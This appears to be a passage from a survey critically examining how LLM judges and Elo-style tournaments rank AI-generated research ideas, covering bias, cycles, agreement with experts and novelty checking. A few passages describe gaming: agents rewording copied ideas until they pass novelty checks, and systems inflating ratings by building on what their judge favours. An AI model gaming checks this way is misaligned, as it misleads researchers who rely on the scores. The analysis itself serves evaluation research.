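They chose five rounds by trying the method on the 1,200 conference submissions and comparing the real review scores of the top ten and bottom ten papers. The gap was 0.56 points after one round, 1.73 after five and 1.30 after six. With only ten papers in each group, the drop after the sixth round and part of the peak at five may be due to chance. A Swiss tournament is better at finding a group of good ideas than a single winner. After five rounds, about one idea in 32 has won every match, so about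 six ideas out of 200 tie for first place.

*EvoSci* (2026), which describes a later ideation system, also uses five rounds. Its prompt states that a top AI conference accepted one of the ideas and rejected the other, so the judge has to choose even when both are equally good or bad.

LigBench compares each idea with published papers rather than with other generated ideas. Its database has 11,164 papers from ICLR 2024, ICLR 2025 and NeurIPS 2024 (another machine-learning conference), with reviewers' scores adjusted for differences between conferences. To keep the judge from rewarding length or style, a model first reduces the idea to its aim, main advance, methods and experiments. The model gives the idea a starting score from 0 to 5, then compares it with related papers on overall rating, contribution and soundness. LigBench scores novelty separately, based mostly on how closely the idea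 resembles existing papers.

After each comparison, an Elo formula updates the idea's score but leaves the paper's score fixed. The formula uses 1.5 in place of the usual 400 because the scale is so short. For example, an idea at 2.5 has an expected share of 18% against a paper at 3.5. If it wins its first match, its score rises to about 2.9. Each step is 5% smaller than the last, other things being equal. Wang and colleagues offer a proof that the score converges, but the shrinking steps would make it converge whatever the verdicts were, so convergence isn't evidence that the score is right.

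They also argue that GPT-5's mistakes do little harm because most occur between papers with nearly equal scores, where they say updates are small. But under the formula, a win or loss between equals moves the score by half the maximum step. A better reason is that mistakes in both directions are likely in such close matches, so they tend to cancel out.

Matches against real papers should show how good an idea is in absolute terms, which an ordinary tournament cannot do. But LigBench's scale seems unreliable. In a test on 50 papers from NeurIPS 2025, accepted papers averaged 2.55 for overall rating and rejected ones 2.04. The order is right, but even the accepted papers scored below the database average of 2.83, which includes rejected papers. Ideas that GPT-5 wrote without an agent averaged 3.69. These ideas are unlikely to be so much better than accepted papers, so the judge probably gives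 them higher scores because of something about the way models write. The reviewers' scores also reflect experimental results, which a new idea doesn't have. The CoI agent, running on GPT-5, averaged 3.47, so by this measure its chain of papers didn't improve on asking the model directly.

### When the ranking steers the search

In these designs, the judge evaluates ideas after an agent has written them. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system that proposes scientific hypotheses, mostly in biomedicine, and runs its tournament while it is still producing them. Each new hypothesis starts with a rating of 1200. The system favours matches between similar hypotheses and gives new and highly rated ones more matches. A model compares each pair of lower-ranked hypotheses in a single reply, but for the top ones it simulates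 a multi-turn debate between scientists before deciding.

The results determine what the system writes next. One agent combines, simplifies or extends the leading hypotheses, and the new versions compete with the originals. Another agent summarises recurring criticisms from the matches, and the system adds this summary to the other agents' prompts. The judge's preferences therefore influence which hypotheses the system generates as well as how they rank.

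Across 203 research goals, the ratings of the best hypotheses rose steadily as the system ran. This is weak evidence that the hypotheses improved, because a system that keeps building on the hypotheses its judge rates highly should produce more that get high ratings, whether or not they are better. Gottweis and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings are not based on independent ground truth. As a check, they ran the system on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Answers with higher ratings were more often correct, and the top-rated answer was correct 78.4% of the time. The tournament therefore seems to rank answers usefully when the question has a correct answer.

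The evidence from experts is much weaker. On 11 research goals, experts ranked the outputs of four systems from 1 (best) to 4. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, but random ranking would give an average of 2.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.34. Four model judges also ranked Co-Scientist first, on a set of 15 goals. The experts' rankings are compatible with that result but provide almost no support for it.

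### What more matches can fix

A tournament can average out a judge's random mistakes. Suppose method A has the better idea on every topic, but the judge notices this only 60% of the time. Over 50 independent topics, A beats B overall about 90% of the time, and over 200 topics more than 99%. A fairly poor judge can therefore produce a good ranking of methods, though its verdict on any single pair of ideas is still unreliable. The topics have to be different, because asking the same judge about the same pair again will often repeat the mistake.

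More matches do not correct a bias. Suppose a fair judge would prefer A's ideas 55% of the time, but the actual judge likes the way B's ideas are written and prefers A's only 45% of the time. B then finishes ahead about 72% of the time over 50 topics and about 99% of the time over 500. The bootstrap interval also narrows around the wrong answer, because it measures only the effect of chance. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, likewise warns that an Elo tournament "amplifies whatever the underlying judge rewards".

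When Wang and colleagues added random mistakes to 30% of LigBench's verdicts, the average error in an idea's score rose from 0.25 to 0.34, which is still fairly small on a 5-point scale. The method can therefore tolerate random mistakes, but mistakes that always favoured the same kind of idea could distort the scores far more.

Using several models as judges may help if their biases differ. *Who can we trust?* proposes combining their verdicts and estimating how reliable each model is. But if all the models favour the same style of writing, they will still agree on the wrong winner.

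A preference for the first or second position is easier to deal with, because researchers can have each pair judged in both orders. A judge who always picks the first idea then gives each idea one win. That pair provides no information about which idea is better, though, and many such pairs make a real difference between methods look smaller.

The position that judges favour varies. When Gottweis and colleagues ran 2,000 matches in both orders, an older Gemini model with a simple prompt favoured the second idea, but the debate prompt almost eliminated the effect. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) found that the direction of the bias depended on the layout of the prompt, and that no layout was best for every judge. Judging every pair in both orders is therefore safer than correcting for a bias measured elsewhere.

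### Cycles

Sometimes a judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. No ranking can agree with all three verdicts. If each of the three wins 70% of its matches against the next, the Bradley-Terry model gives them equal ratings and predicts a 50% win rate in every pairing instead of 70%.

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured how often this happens when models judge answers to everyday instructions. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, 4.0% to 8.5% of cases were inconsistent in this way, and the rate was highest when the three competitors were about equally good. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, it was 20.9% to 22.9%. A judge who tossed a coin for each pair would produce a cycle 25% of the time, so GPT-3.5-Turbo did only slightly better than chance.

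Later models are not always more consistent. In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a study of long answers to questions, the rate of cycles was 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5. Position bias probably causes many of these cycles. In the study of summaries, cycles made up at most 1.7% of cases once the researchers kept only verdicts that stayed the same in both orders. Rates for research ideas could be higher, since *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) notes that cycles are very common when the alternatives are nearly equal.

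Even a careful judge can produce a cycle. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) suggests that a model may switch between several preferences, each consistent on its own. This could happen with research ideas when different criteria favor different ideas. Suppose three ideas rank A, B, C on novelty; B, C, A on feasibility; and C, A, B on significance. A judge who picks the idea that wins on two of the three criteria will prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Idea Arena reduces this problem by rating each criterion separately.

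Cycles between individual answers may also disappear when the results are averaged. Xu and colleagues found no cycles among the overall win rates of 20 models when GPT-4-Turbo judged every pair in both orders. Researchers can check for cycles by comparing the fitted ratings with the actual results. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) describes a more formal method, the Hodge decomposition, which separates the part of the results that fits a single ranking from the part that forms cycles.

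### Who else enters

An Elo rating depends on the other competitors. The eight human-judged ratings in Idea Arena average 1000, with the CoI agent at 1102 and the AI Scientist last at 804. If Li and colleagues had left out the AI Scientist and kept the average at 1000, the CoI agent would have had a rating of about 1074 with the same ideas. So ratings from different tournaments can't be compared.

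The gaps between ratings are more stable, but only if the Bradley-Terry model fits the results. If one method does especially well against a particular kind of opponent, adding more opponents of that kind will raise its rating relative to the rest.

The problem is worse when every competitor meets only the same fixed opponent. Xu and colleagues found that the ranking of models depended on whether that opponent was Llama 3 70B or Claude 3 Opus. A round-robin with Bradley-Terry ratings agreed better with Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard based on people's votes, with a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 86.3%, compared with 82.1% for the fixed opponent. They also propose adding a new model to an existing ranking by comparing it only with opponents close to its estimated level. With 20 models already ranked, this takes 5 opponents instead of 20, and the results are almost the same.

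LigBench's large set of fixed opponents makes its scores less sensitive to this choice. When Wang and colleagues used papers from only one of the three conferences, the overall ratings changed by 2.0% to 3.2%.

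## How well model judges match human preferences between ideas

More matches can't correct a judge's bias, so a tournament's ranking is useful only if the judge's preferences match experts' preferences. This matters beyond Idea Arena because the newest agents also depend on model judges. For example, *InsightPro* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses two model judges to compare its system with earlier ones.

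### The human check in Idea Arena

In the human version of Idea Arena, the ten experts each judged 140 pairs of ideas. Li and colleagues gave them the same definitions of the five criteria that the model received, plus an example of a good and a bad idea for each criterion. The bad example for novelty was to improve image classification with ResNet, a standard design. Li and colleagues otherwise kept training to a minimum so that the experts would rely on their own judgment.

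On average, GPT-4o chose the same winner as the expert 74.9% of the time. Agreement was highest on clarity (78.2%) and lowest on novelty (70.7%). In the preprint of *Chain of Ideas*, which compared six methods instead of eight, the average was 70.8%. Adding SciAgent and the agent from Si and colleagues created 13 new pairings. If the verdicts on the original 15 stayed the same, GPT-4o must have agreed with the experts on about 80% of the new ones. The average would then have risen because of which methods were added rather than because the judge improved.

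Li and colleagues describe GPT-4o's 74.9% agreement with human choices in Idea Arena as close to the human-to-human agreement that Si and colleagues mention. Si and colleagues give figures of 56.1% for their own reviewers, 66.0% for NeurIPS 2021 and 71.9% for ICLR 2024. GPT-4o's figure is higher than all three, but the human figures measure how well one group of reviewers can tell apart items that another group placed in the top and bottom quarters, while Idea Arena counts single choices between two ideas, some of them from much weaker methods.

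No model judge did measurably better than guessing on Si and colleagues' measure, and the AI Scientist's automated reviewer scored only 43.3%. The test was small, but it doesn't show that models match people.

Idea Arena had only one expert judge each pair, so it did not measure how often two experts would agree. Li and colleagues argue that the large number of comparisons reduces the effect of personal bias. This is true of the methods' ratings, but measuring agreement would still require two experts to judge the same pair.

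### Where the experts and the models differ

The table gives each method's average rating over the five criteria.

| Method | Human experts | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real Paper | 1116 | 1130 | 1126 | 1149 |
| CoI agent | 1102 | 1129 | 1127 | 1120 |
| RAG | 1037 | 952 | 952 | 953 |
| GPT-Researcher | 1009 | 1019 | 1018 | 1016 |
| Si and colleagues' agent | 1004 | 1095 | 1095 | 1097 |
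| ResearchAgent | 994 | 1017 | 1006 | 1015 |
| SciAgent | 934 | 836 | 836 | 834 |
| The AI Scientist | 804 | 822 | 841 | 818 |

The experts and the models agree on the top two and the bottom two, but not on the four in between. The experts rated RAG 33 points above Si and colleagues' agent, which corresponds to RAG winning about 55% of the time. GPT-4o rated RAG 143 points below that agent, which corresponds to RAG winning about 31% of the time. A researcher who relied on GPT-4o would have picked Si and colleagues' agent, which is much more complicated and whose ideas the experts liked slightly less.

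Most of this disagreement is about how new and how promising the ideas are. On novelty, the experts rated the two methods about equal, while GPT-4o rated RAG 245 points lower. On feasibility, GPT-4o rated them about equal, while the experts rated RAG 44 points higher.

The arrival of Si and colleagues' agent also shows how much a lead depends on who enters. In the preprint, GPT-4o put the CoI agent 108 points ahead of the next automated method, GPT-Researcher. In the published version, it was only 34 points ahead of Si and colleagues' agent. (The published text still names GPT-Researcher as the runner-up, but the ratings show otherwise.)

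The three model judges agree unusually closely on the two methods added after the preprint, Si and colleagues' agent and SciAgent. On every criterion, their ratings are within 3 points of each other for Si and colleagues' agent and within 6 for SciAgent, while their ratings of the CoI agent differ by as much as 76 points. Three models working separately would be unlikely to match so closely on just these two methods, so the results may not be fully independent. Li and colleagues do not comment on this. It would be safer not to count the three judges as three separate votes for Si and colleagues' agent over RAG.

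Even without this problem, a second or third model judge may add little. The models' ratings correlated at 0.98 to 0.99 with one another, but only at about 0.83 with the experts' ratings. Si and colleagues warn that a model could be more consistent than human reviewers because it relies on irrelevant features of the text. Agreement between models is therefore poor evidence that their ratings are right.

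The claim that the CoI agent's ideas match those of humans is based on comparing the agent with Real Paper. The next table shows how far the agent was ahead (+) or behind (−) on each criterion.

| Criterion | Human experts | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | +41 | +83 | +51 | +78 |
| Significance | +30 | +78 | +61 | +70 |
| Clarity | −44 | −69 | −49 | −122 |
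| Feasibility | −71 | −135 | −84 | −179 |
| Expected effectiveness | −29 | +40 | +26 | +7 |
| Average | −14 | −1 | +1 | −29 |

On the first four criteria, the models agree with the experts about which ideas are better but score them further apart. All three gave the CoI agent a larger lead in novelty and a larger deficit in feasibility than the experts did. These differences mostly cancel out in the average, so GPT-4o's near-tie of 1130 to 1129 combines a strong preference for the CoI agent on novelty with a strong preference against it on feasibility.

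The experts favoured the real papers on expected effectiveness, while all three models favoured the agent's ideas. Each gap has a standard deviation of roughly 25 points, so the agent's 7-point lead with Claude as judge means very little. GPT-4o disagrees with the experts most clearly. Its gap differs from theirs by 69 points, which is about two standard deviations of that difference. A mistake on this criterion could do the most harm, because someone deciding which idea to test wants to know whether it will work.

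Li and colleagues also held a tournament for the experiment designs, where agreement averaged 73.0%. In this tournament, GPT-4o favoured the real papers over the CoI agent by 47 points, while the experts favoured them by only 8.

### How the design could affect the result

A judge can agree with experts fairly often without being able to tell a good idea from a bad one. According to the Elo formula, a judge that ignored the ideas' content and always chose the idea from the method with the higher human rating would agree with the experts about 65% of the time. It would agree about 78% of the time when the AI Scientist was one of the competitors, but only 59% of the time among the six strongest methods. GPT-4o agreed with the experts 74.9% of the time overall, about ten points more than this hypothetical judge, so it was probably also responding to the ideas themselves. But it would probably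 agree less often on a set of closely matched ideas.

If the experts recognised some of the real papers they had picked, they may have considered those ideas less new but also more likely to work, because they would have known that the methods had succeeded. GPT-4o couldn't have recognised the papers, which came out after its training data ended. Some of the disagreement about expected effectiveness may therefore reflect what the experts already knew rather than poor judgment by the models.

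A careful reader can often guess the source of an idea even when it is hidden. In *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026), reviewers guessed that 86% of the generated proposals were AI-generated, but they also guessed this for 39% of the human papers. Guessing was probably harder in Idea Arena, where all the ideas had the same format.

Another concern is that the CoI agent selects its final idea using comparisons made by a language model. Si and colleagues' agent also ranks its proposals this way, while RAG does not. If GPT-4o's preferences differ from the experts', this selection would favour ideas that GPT-4o rates more highly than experts do. The ratings fit this explanation. GPT-4o rated the CoI agent 27 points higher than the experts did, Si and colleagues' agent 91 points higher and RAG 85 points lower. However, three methods are too few to establish the cause, and a preference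 for a certain writing style could produce the same pattern.

The experts' verdicts answer this concern well, because the experts had no part in selecting the agent's ideas and still ranked the agent first among the automated methods on all five criteria. Its smallest lead over RAG, 32 points on feasibility, could be due to chance. The human results therefore support the claim that the CoI agent was better than six other automated methods running on GPT-4o. The claim that it matches human researchers is much weaker, because it depends on how one interprets Real Paper.

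### Ideation Arena

Ideation Arena, which Chen and colleagues released in August 2026, contains a much larger set of human comparisons, with over 6,000 from 105 computer scientists. It covers 24 systems, made up of 14 models and five agent designs that each ran on both GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3.2. The CoI agent was not included.

Chen and colleagues gave every system literature from the reference lists of 2,191 published papers, each of which proposed a method and had at least ten citations. They matched each comparison to an expert in the field and hid the systems' names. The experts could not look anything up, so they judged novelty from the supplied abstracts and what they already knew.

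GPT-5.1 came first in overall quality with a rating of 1293.8. AI-Researcher running on DeepSeek V3.2 came second with 1276.5. This AI-Researcher is a 2025 agent by Tang and colleagues, not the agent by Si and colleagues that has the same name in *Chain of Ideas*. Claude 4.5 Opus and Claude 4.5 Sonnet followed at about 1221 each, and no other system was above 1135.

The agents' ratings show how much each design added to its base model. One design, Virtual Scientists, simulates teams of researchers who discuss ideas, and another, MOOSE-Chem, generates hypotheses in chemistry.

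| Design | On DeepSeek V3.2 | On GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | 1099.5 | 829.9 |
| AI-Researcher (Tang et al.) | 1276.5 | 971.8 |
| Virtual Scientists | 930.0 | 843.2 |
| ResearchAgent | 910.6 | 838.9 |
| SciMON | 871.7 | 728.1 |
| MOOSE-Chem | 820.9 | 675.2 |

With DeepSeek V3.2, experts judged the ideas from four of the five agent designs to be worse than the base model's. With the weaker GPT-4o, two designs did clearly worse than the base model, while Virtual Scientists and ResearchAgent were about level with it. AI-Researcher raised the rating by 177 points on DeepSeek V3.2 and by 142 on GPT-4o. A lead of 177 points means winning about 73% of pairwise comparisons.

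Chen and colleagues turned off all literature searches to give every system the same information, so these results are not a fair test of the original agents. ResearchAgent lost its paper search and its lookup of related concepts, and MOOSE-Chem lost its chemistry papers. AI-Researcher kept only its process of developing several directions, selecting one and writing a structured proposal. The results suggest that this process helps by itself and that many other kinds of added discussion and revision do not. They can't show whether a well-chosen line of papers would help.

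In small trials in biology and physics, with four experts in each, GPT-5.1 ranked first, AI-Researcher on DeepSeek V3.2 second, DeepSeek V3.2 alone third and GPT-4o last. The order is the same as in computer science, but the uncertainty is large because there were only about 50 comparisons per expert.

### How often the judges are right

Chen and colleagues then asked the 14 models to judge the same pairs of ideas. A model scored one point for choosing the expert's winner and half a point whenever the expert had declared a tie. On overall quality, scores ranged from 59.5% for GPT-4o to 72.6% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, compared with about 51% for guessing. GPT-5.1, whose ideas the experts liked best, scored only 64.3% as a judge, so being good at producing ideas did not guarantee being good at judging them.

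The models did worst on feasibility, where only three scored above 60%. Chen and colleagues suggest that models have trouble spotting ideas that sound plausible but have flawed methods. Zhong and colleagues likewise cite work in which model judges rated unsound ideas as sound. But the experts also agreed with each other least on feasibility, so part of the problem may be that feasibility is hard for anyone to judge.

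Evidence from other sciences is similar. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, had models write hypotheses based on the puzzles in recent preprints, mostly in biology and medicine. The scientists who wrote those preprints supplied 25,139 sets of ratings. When model judges compared two hypotheses directly, they matched the scientist's preference 53% to 61% of the time, and their choices changed when the researchers reworded the question without changing its meaning.

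The judges in that study included older models such as Gemini 2.5 Flash, so newer ones may do better. Bao and colleagues also trained a fairly small model, Qwen3-14B, on the authors' preferences, and it reached 69% on novelty in biology. The preferences therefore contain patterns that the judges without this training missed, so the authors' inconsistency cannot fully explain the low scores.

### Why a judge can agree with experts more than they agree with each other

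Chen and colleagues report that two experts agreed on overall quality 56.8% of the time. A judge that always sides with the majority will agree with individual experts more often than they agree with each other, so the best model judge's higher figure of 72.6% doesn't show that it is better than a human expert.

Suppose a share p of experts would prefer the first of two ideas. Two experts picked at random agree with probability:

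p² + (1 − p)² = ½ + 2(p − ½)²

If a proportion p of experts prefer the first of two ideas, the best possible judge picks the majority's favourite and agrees with a random expert with probability ½ + |p − ½|. For example, if 70% of experts prefer the first idea, the best judge agrees with a random expert 70% of the time, while two random experts agree with each other 58% of the time.

The value of p varies from pair to pair, but the average of |p − ½| can never exceed the square root of the average of (p − ½)². So if experts agree with each other at an average rate A, no judge can agree with them at a rate higher than:

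½ + √((A − ½) / 2)

With A at 56.8%, the limit is 68.4%. Gemini 3 Pro Preview's 72.6% exceeds it, which would be impossible if both figures described the same comparisons in the same way. One known difference is that the experts' figure covers only the 3,888 comparisons that at least two experts judged, while the model's covers the whole set. The comparisons with only one expert may have been easier.

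The method of counting agreement may also differ. Chen and colleagues also report Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, which was 0.61 for the experts. Given how often these experts declared ties, an alpha that high would normally require identical verdicts in at least two-thirds of cases, so the 56.8% is probably not a simple share of matching verdicts.

By the same formula, ignoring ties, GPT-4o could have reached 74.9% in Idea Arena only if two experts would have agreed at least 62% of the time. This is plausible, since some of the methods were much weaker than others.

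It is fairer to measure experts' agreement with each other and a model's agreement with experts on the same pairs. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) had five experts compare each of ten pairs of research reports written by an automated system. The experts agreed with each other 58% of the time, and GPT-5.5 agreed with an individual expert 68% of the time. The highest agreement any judge could have reached was 70%, so GPT-5.5 may have been about as good as a judge can be. But with only ten pairs, the 95% interval for its agreement runs from 54% to 80%. The reports also described completed projects, which may be easier to judge than ideas.

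Studies that use scores have a similar problem. In *IdeaScientist*, two experts scored 50 proposals, and their scores correlated at 0.56. The three best model judges correlated at 0.51 to 0.59 with the experts' average score, which the study describes as comparable. But an average is less noisy than one person's scores, so a third expert who correlated at 0.56 with each of the other two would correlate at about 0.63 with their average. The models were slightly below that, although 50 proposals are too few to be sure of the difference.

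The treatment of ties can change the result even more. *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026) excludes ties and reports agreement of 76.7% on predicted impact and 72.4% on originality. It gives the second figure as 43 out of 60, which is 71.7%. With about 60 comparisons, each percentage has a standard error of nearly 6 points. Suppose a model and a person choose the same winner in 60 of 100 comparisons and opposite winners in 20, and only one of them declares a tie in the other 20. Their agreement is 75% if the ties are excluded, but 60% if those ties count as disagreements.

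### The order of the ideas

Chen and colleagues also had 11 of the judges compare 500 pairs of ideas in both orders. The table gives results for seven of these judges. The first two columns come from the full set of comparisons, and the third shows how often a judge's verdict on overall quality stayed the same when the order changed.

| Judge | Overall quality | Feasibility | Same verdict in both orders |
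|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 65.5% | 57.5% | 92.5% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 68.8% | 60.0% | 90.4% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 64.6% | 57.2% | 88.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 64.3% | 57.7% | 86.6% |
| Kimi K2 (Thinking) | 65.1% | 57.9% | 83.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 63.3% | 57.9% | 71.3% |
| GPT-4o | 59.5% | 55.7% | 45.0% |

In a test outside Idea Arena, GPT-4o changed its verdict more than half the time when the two ideas were shown in the opposite order. GPT-4o was also the main judge in Idea Arena, where Li and colleagues had it judge every pair in both orders, so this inconsistency could not favour any method. But if it changed its verdict as often there, fewer than half of the pairings helped to distinguish the methods. The rate may have been different, because Idea Arena used a different prompt and different ideas.

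GPT-4o was fairly accurate when it gave the same verdict in both orders. Its accuracy over all verdicts in both orders was 61.7%. If its reversed verdicts were right half the time, the consistent ones must have matched the experts about 76% of the time. These were probably the easier pairs, so it would be misleading to report only the consistent verdicts without saying how many there were.

A more consistent judge can be less accurate. On the 500 pairs, Claude 4.5 Sonnet was more consistent than Kimi K2 but less accurate, at 65.3% compared with 70.3%. On the full set, Claude 4.5 Sonnet was more accurate, so differences of a few points between judges evidently depend on which pairs they judge.

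### The length of the ideas

Both experts and models tend to prefer longer proposals. In Chen and colleagues' comparisons between systems rated within 100 points of each other, experts chose the longer proposal on overall quality 55.8% of the time, and models did so 58.9% of the time. The models' preference for length was strongest on significance (62.0%) and almost absent on feasibility (50.9%).

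A preference of this size can change a ranking considerably. Chen and colleagues adjusted for it by adding a term for the relative length of the two proposals to the Bradley-Terry model. The correlation between the adjusted and original rankings ranged from 0.75 (for specificity) to 0.88 (for significance). For overall quality it was 0.84, which means a typical system moved about four places out of 24.

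By contrast, the ranking hardly changed when Chen and colleagues used only half of the experts (0.98) or left out one research field at a time (0.998), so it does not depend on a few people or one topic. These checks cannot detect a preference that most of the experts share, because any half of the experts will share it too.

It is unclear whether the original or the adjusted ranking is better. Some of the low-ranked systems wrote only short overviews with no equations, algorithms or experimental plan, and an expert has good reason to prefer a proposal that includes them. Adjusting for length removes part of this advantage along with any reward for padding. Researchers could separate the two effects by having experts compare versions of the same idea that differ in length but not in technical detail.

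## Why models misjudge novelty

A judge can tell whether a proposal is clear by reading it, and can often find a flaw in the method by thinking it through. Novelty is harder to judge because it depends on what has already been published, and reading the proposal alone cannot rule out an earlier paper with the same idea. This may be one reason why GPT-4o agreed with the experts in Idea Arena less often on novelty than on any other criterion.

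### How a novelty check goes wrong

To judge whether an idea is new, a person or a program has to find the closest earlier work, compare its substance with the idea's, and decide how much difference is enough.

A search can miss a paper that already contains the idea. Suppose an agent proposes training a model on librarians' eye movements to catch made-up references, and somebody has already published this as "gaze-supervised bibliographic anomaly detection". A search for "librarians" and "made-up references" could easily miss that paper, and many checkers read only the top five or ten results. A model that judges without searching also knows nothing published after its training data ended.

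Even when a model compares a proposal with the right paper, names can mislead it. One proposal from Si and colleagues' agent, "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", estimates how confident a language model should be by sampling several answers and measuring how similar they are to one another. *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2025) points out that an existing paper had already described essentially this method under a different name. A model can also make the opposite mistake and treat two works as similar in substance because they share vocabulary, as with Graph of Thoughts and GraphGPT.

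Scoring novelty by text similarity can lead to both mistakes. In LigBench, Wang and colleagues base 70% of the novelty score on how closely an idea's text resembles the papers retrieved for it, and 30% on a model's estimate. Suppose a reworded copy gets 4 out of 5 on the first part because its wording is unusual. If the model recognises the copy and gives it 0, the final score is still 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 0 = 2.8.

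The last step is deciding how different an idea must be to count as novel. Suppose the closest paper to the librarian idea used programmers' eye movements to find bugs. *Literature-Grounded Novelty Assessment of Scientific Ideas* (Shahid, Radensky and colleagues, 2025) counts an idea as novel if it differs from every retrieved paper in at least one core respect, such as its purpose or mechanism. The librarian idea would pass, because catching false references is a different purpose from finding bugs. *AlphaIdeaBench* (2026) grades the problem and the method separately from 1 to 5, and gives a routine extension of an existing problem, which the librarian idea might be seen as, only a 2 for problem novelty. Two judges could therefore agree on what earlier work had done and still reach opposite verdicts on whether the idea is novel.

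### Experts who searched for the source

In most studies, experts rate an idea's novelty. Gupta and Pruthi instead asked 13 experts to look for earlier work that each idea might have come from. The experts examined 50 generated research documents, from systems that included Si and colleagues' agent and the AI Scientist. When an expert reported a match, Gupta and Pruthi asked the earlier paper's authors to confirm it.

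They confirmed that 12 of the 50 documents (24%) matched an existing method step by step or borrowed a significant part of one. The count rises to 18 (36%) if the experts' unconfirmed reports are included. Most of the other documents resembled earlier work to some degree, and only a few seemed completely new. Because the sample is small, the 95% interval around the 24% is wide, from about 14% to 37%. The true rate could also be higher because the experts may have missed some sources.

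None of these documents credited the earlier work, and all had passed the agents' built-in checks. Gupta and Pruthi also tested automatic detectors in controlled experiments and found them inadequate for catching copied ideas. Software that looks for matching text can miss them because a model can describe someone else's method without repeating any sentences.

The AI Scientist team objected that many of the uncited overlaps were omissions of a kind common among human authors. This is a fair point, and it would matter a great deal if the charge were plagiarism, but it matters less for novelty. A proposal that matches an earlier method step by step contains nothing new, and adding the missing citation would only make that obvious.

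A better objection is that the 13 experts searched only for the sources of generated documents. If they had spent as long on 50 proposals by doctoral students, they would presumably have found some copies there too, though nobody knows how many. After a reviewer complained that the paper had no control group, Pruthi and Gupta (2025) added an analysis of human-written papers from PeerRead, a public collection of papers and reviews, but the experts did not search for the sources of those papers. The study is therefore good evidence that copying is common in generated ideas, but much weaker evidence that it is more common than in human ones.

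### Why copies can end up at the top

Suppose 20 of 100 ideas are copies, and an imperfect checker flags 60% of copies and 10% of fresh ideas. It would flag 12 copies and 8 fresh ideas, and miss the other 8 copies.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Fresh ideas | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Of the 80 ideas that pass, 8 are still copies, so the checker has cut the share of copies from 20% to 10%. It has also thrown out 8 fresh ideas. More generally, if a share p of the ideas are copies, and the checker flags a share d of copies and a share f of fresh ideas, the share of copies among those that pass is:

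p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

An agent usually then picks the highest-scoring ideas, which can undo the improvement. Suppose a judge picks the best ten of the 80. If its scores were unrelated to copying, about one of the ten would be a copy. But a copied method has often held up in experiments and peer review, so it probably looks more coherent and more likely to work than a new idea. The remaining copies are also the ones whose origin is hard to see, so they may score well on novelty too. If four of the eight remaining copies make the top ten, 40% of the chosen ideas are copies, twice the share in the original batch.

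An agent that rewrites an idea until it passes the novelty check adds to the problem, because changing the wording may be enough to pass. The Chain-of-Ideas agent's check is lenient, so passing it this way is especially easy. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) raises a similar worry about tuning systems to human ratings. It cites Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being reliable once it becomes a target.

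### Finding ideas whose novelty is known

To test how well a model judges novelty, researchers need ideas whose novelty is already known. Liu and Zhai (2026) explain in *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics* that most studies use noisy substitutes, such as citation counts or review scores. Lin, Peng and Fang used publication dates in *Evaluating and Enhancing Large Language Models for Novelty Assessment in Scholarly Publications*. They collected 15,000 pairs of papers published two to ten years apart and assumed that the later paper in each pair was more novel. This method is easy to apply, but many recent papers are routine, and a model could score well just by recognising newer terminology.

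The most thorough test so far is in *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues, 2026), from the Allen Institute for AI. Its answer key comes from reviews of papers submitted to ICLR 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 picked out passages in which a reviewer praised or disputed a paper's originality. A doctoral student checked 50 of these passages and agreed with the model's reading of 47.

A paper counted as novel if it was accepted, its average rating was in the top tenth of its area, and most reviewers praised its originality while none disputed it. A paper counted as unoriginal if it met the opposite conditions. This left 154 novel papers and 145 unoriginal ones. The judges saw only the abstracts, from which a model had removed the experimental results.

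To test judges on generated ideas, Sternlicht and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 154 ideas. It received only the name of a research area, with no papers and no chance to revise. They assumed that each generated idea was less novel than the top-rated human paper it was paired with. As a check, a computer science professor compared 30 pairs without knowing which idea was generated. In 25 of them, the strongest judge model had failed to choose the human idea. The professor chose the human idea all 30 times and considered none of the generated ones novel. This is one person's opinion, but it covers the cases where the assumption was most likely to be wrong.

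### What the judges got right

The study tested six models whose training data ended before the submission deadline. They are no longer the newest, but a newer model's training data might include the papers and their reviews. Each model judged every pair three times in each order, and the idea with more votes won. The table shows how often each model chose the novel paper, with ties counting as half. In the middle column and the last two, each pair has one human idea and one generated idea.

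| Judge | Two human ideas, standard prompt | Human and generated, standard prompt | Told that reviewers found one idea novel | Asked only which idea is novel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.2% | 57.1% | 66.2% | 44.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 81.5% | 72.1% | 95.5% | 77.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.8% | 88.0% | 100.0% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 87.0% | 66.6% | 82.5% | 60.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 85.4% | 77.3% | 84.4% | 78.2% |
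| GPT-5.4 | 85.4% | 80.5% | 94.8% | 45.8% |

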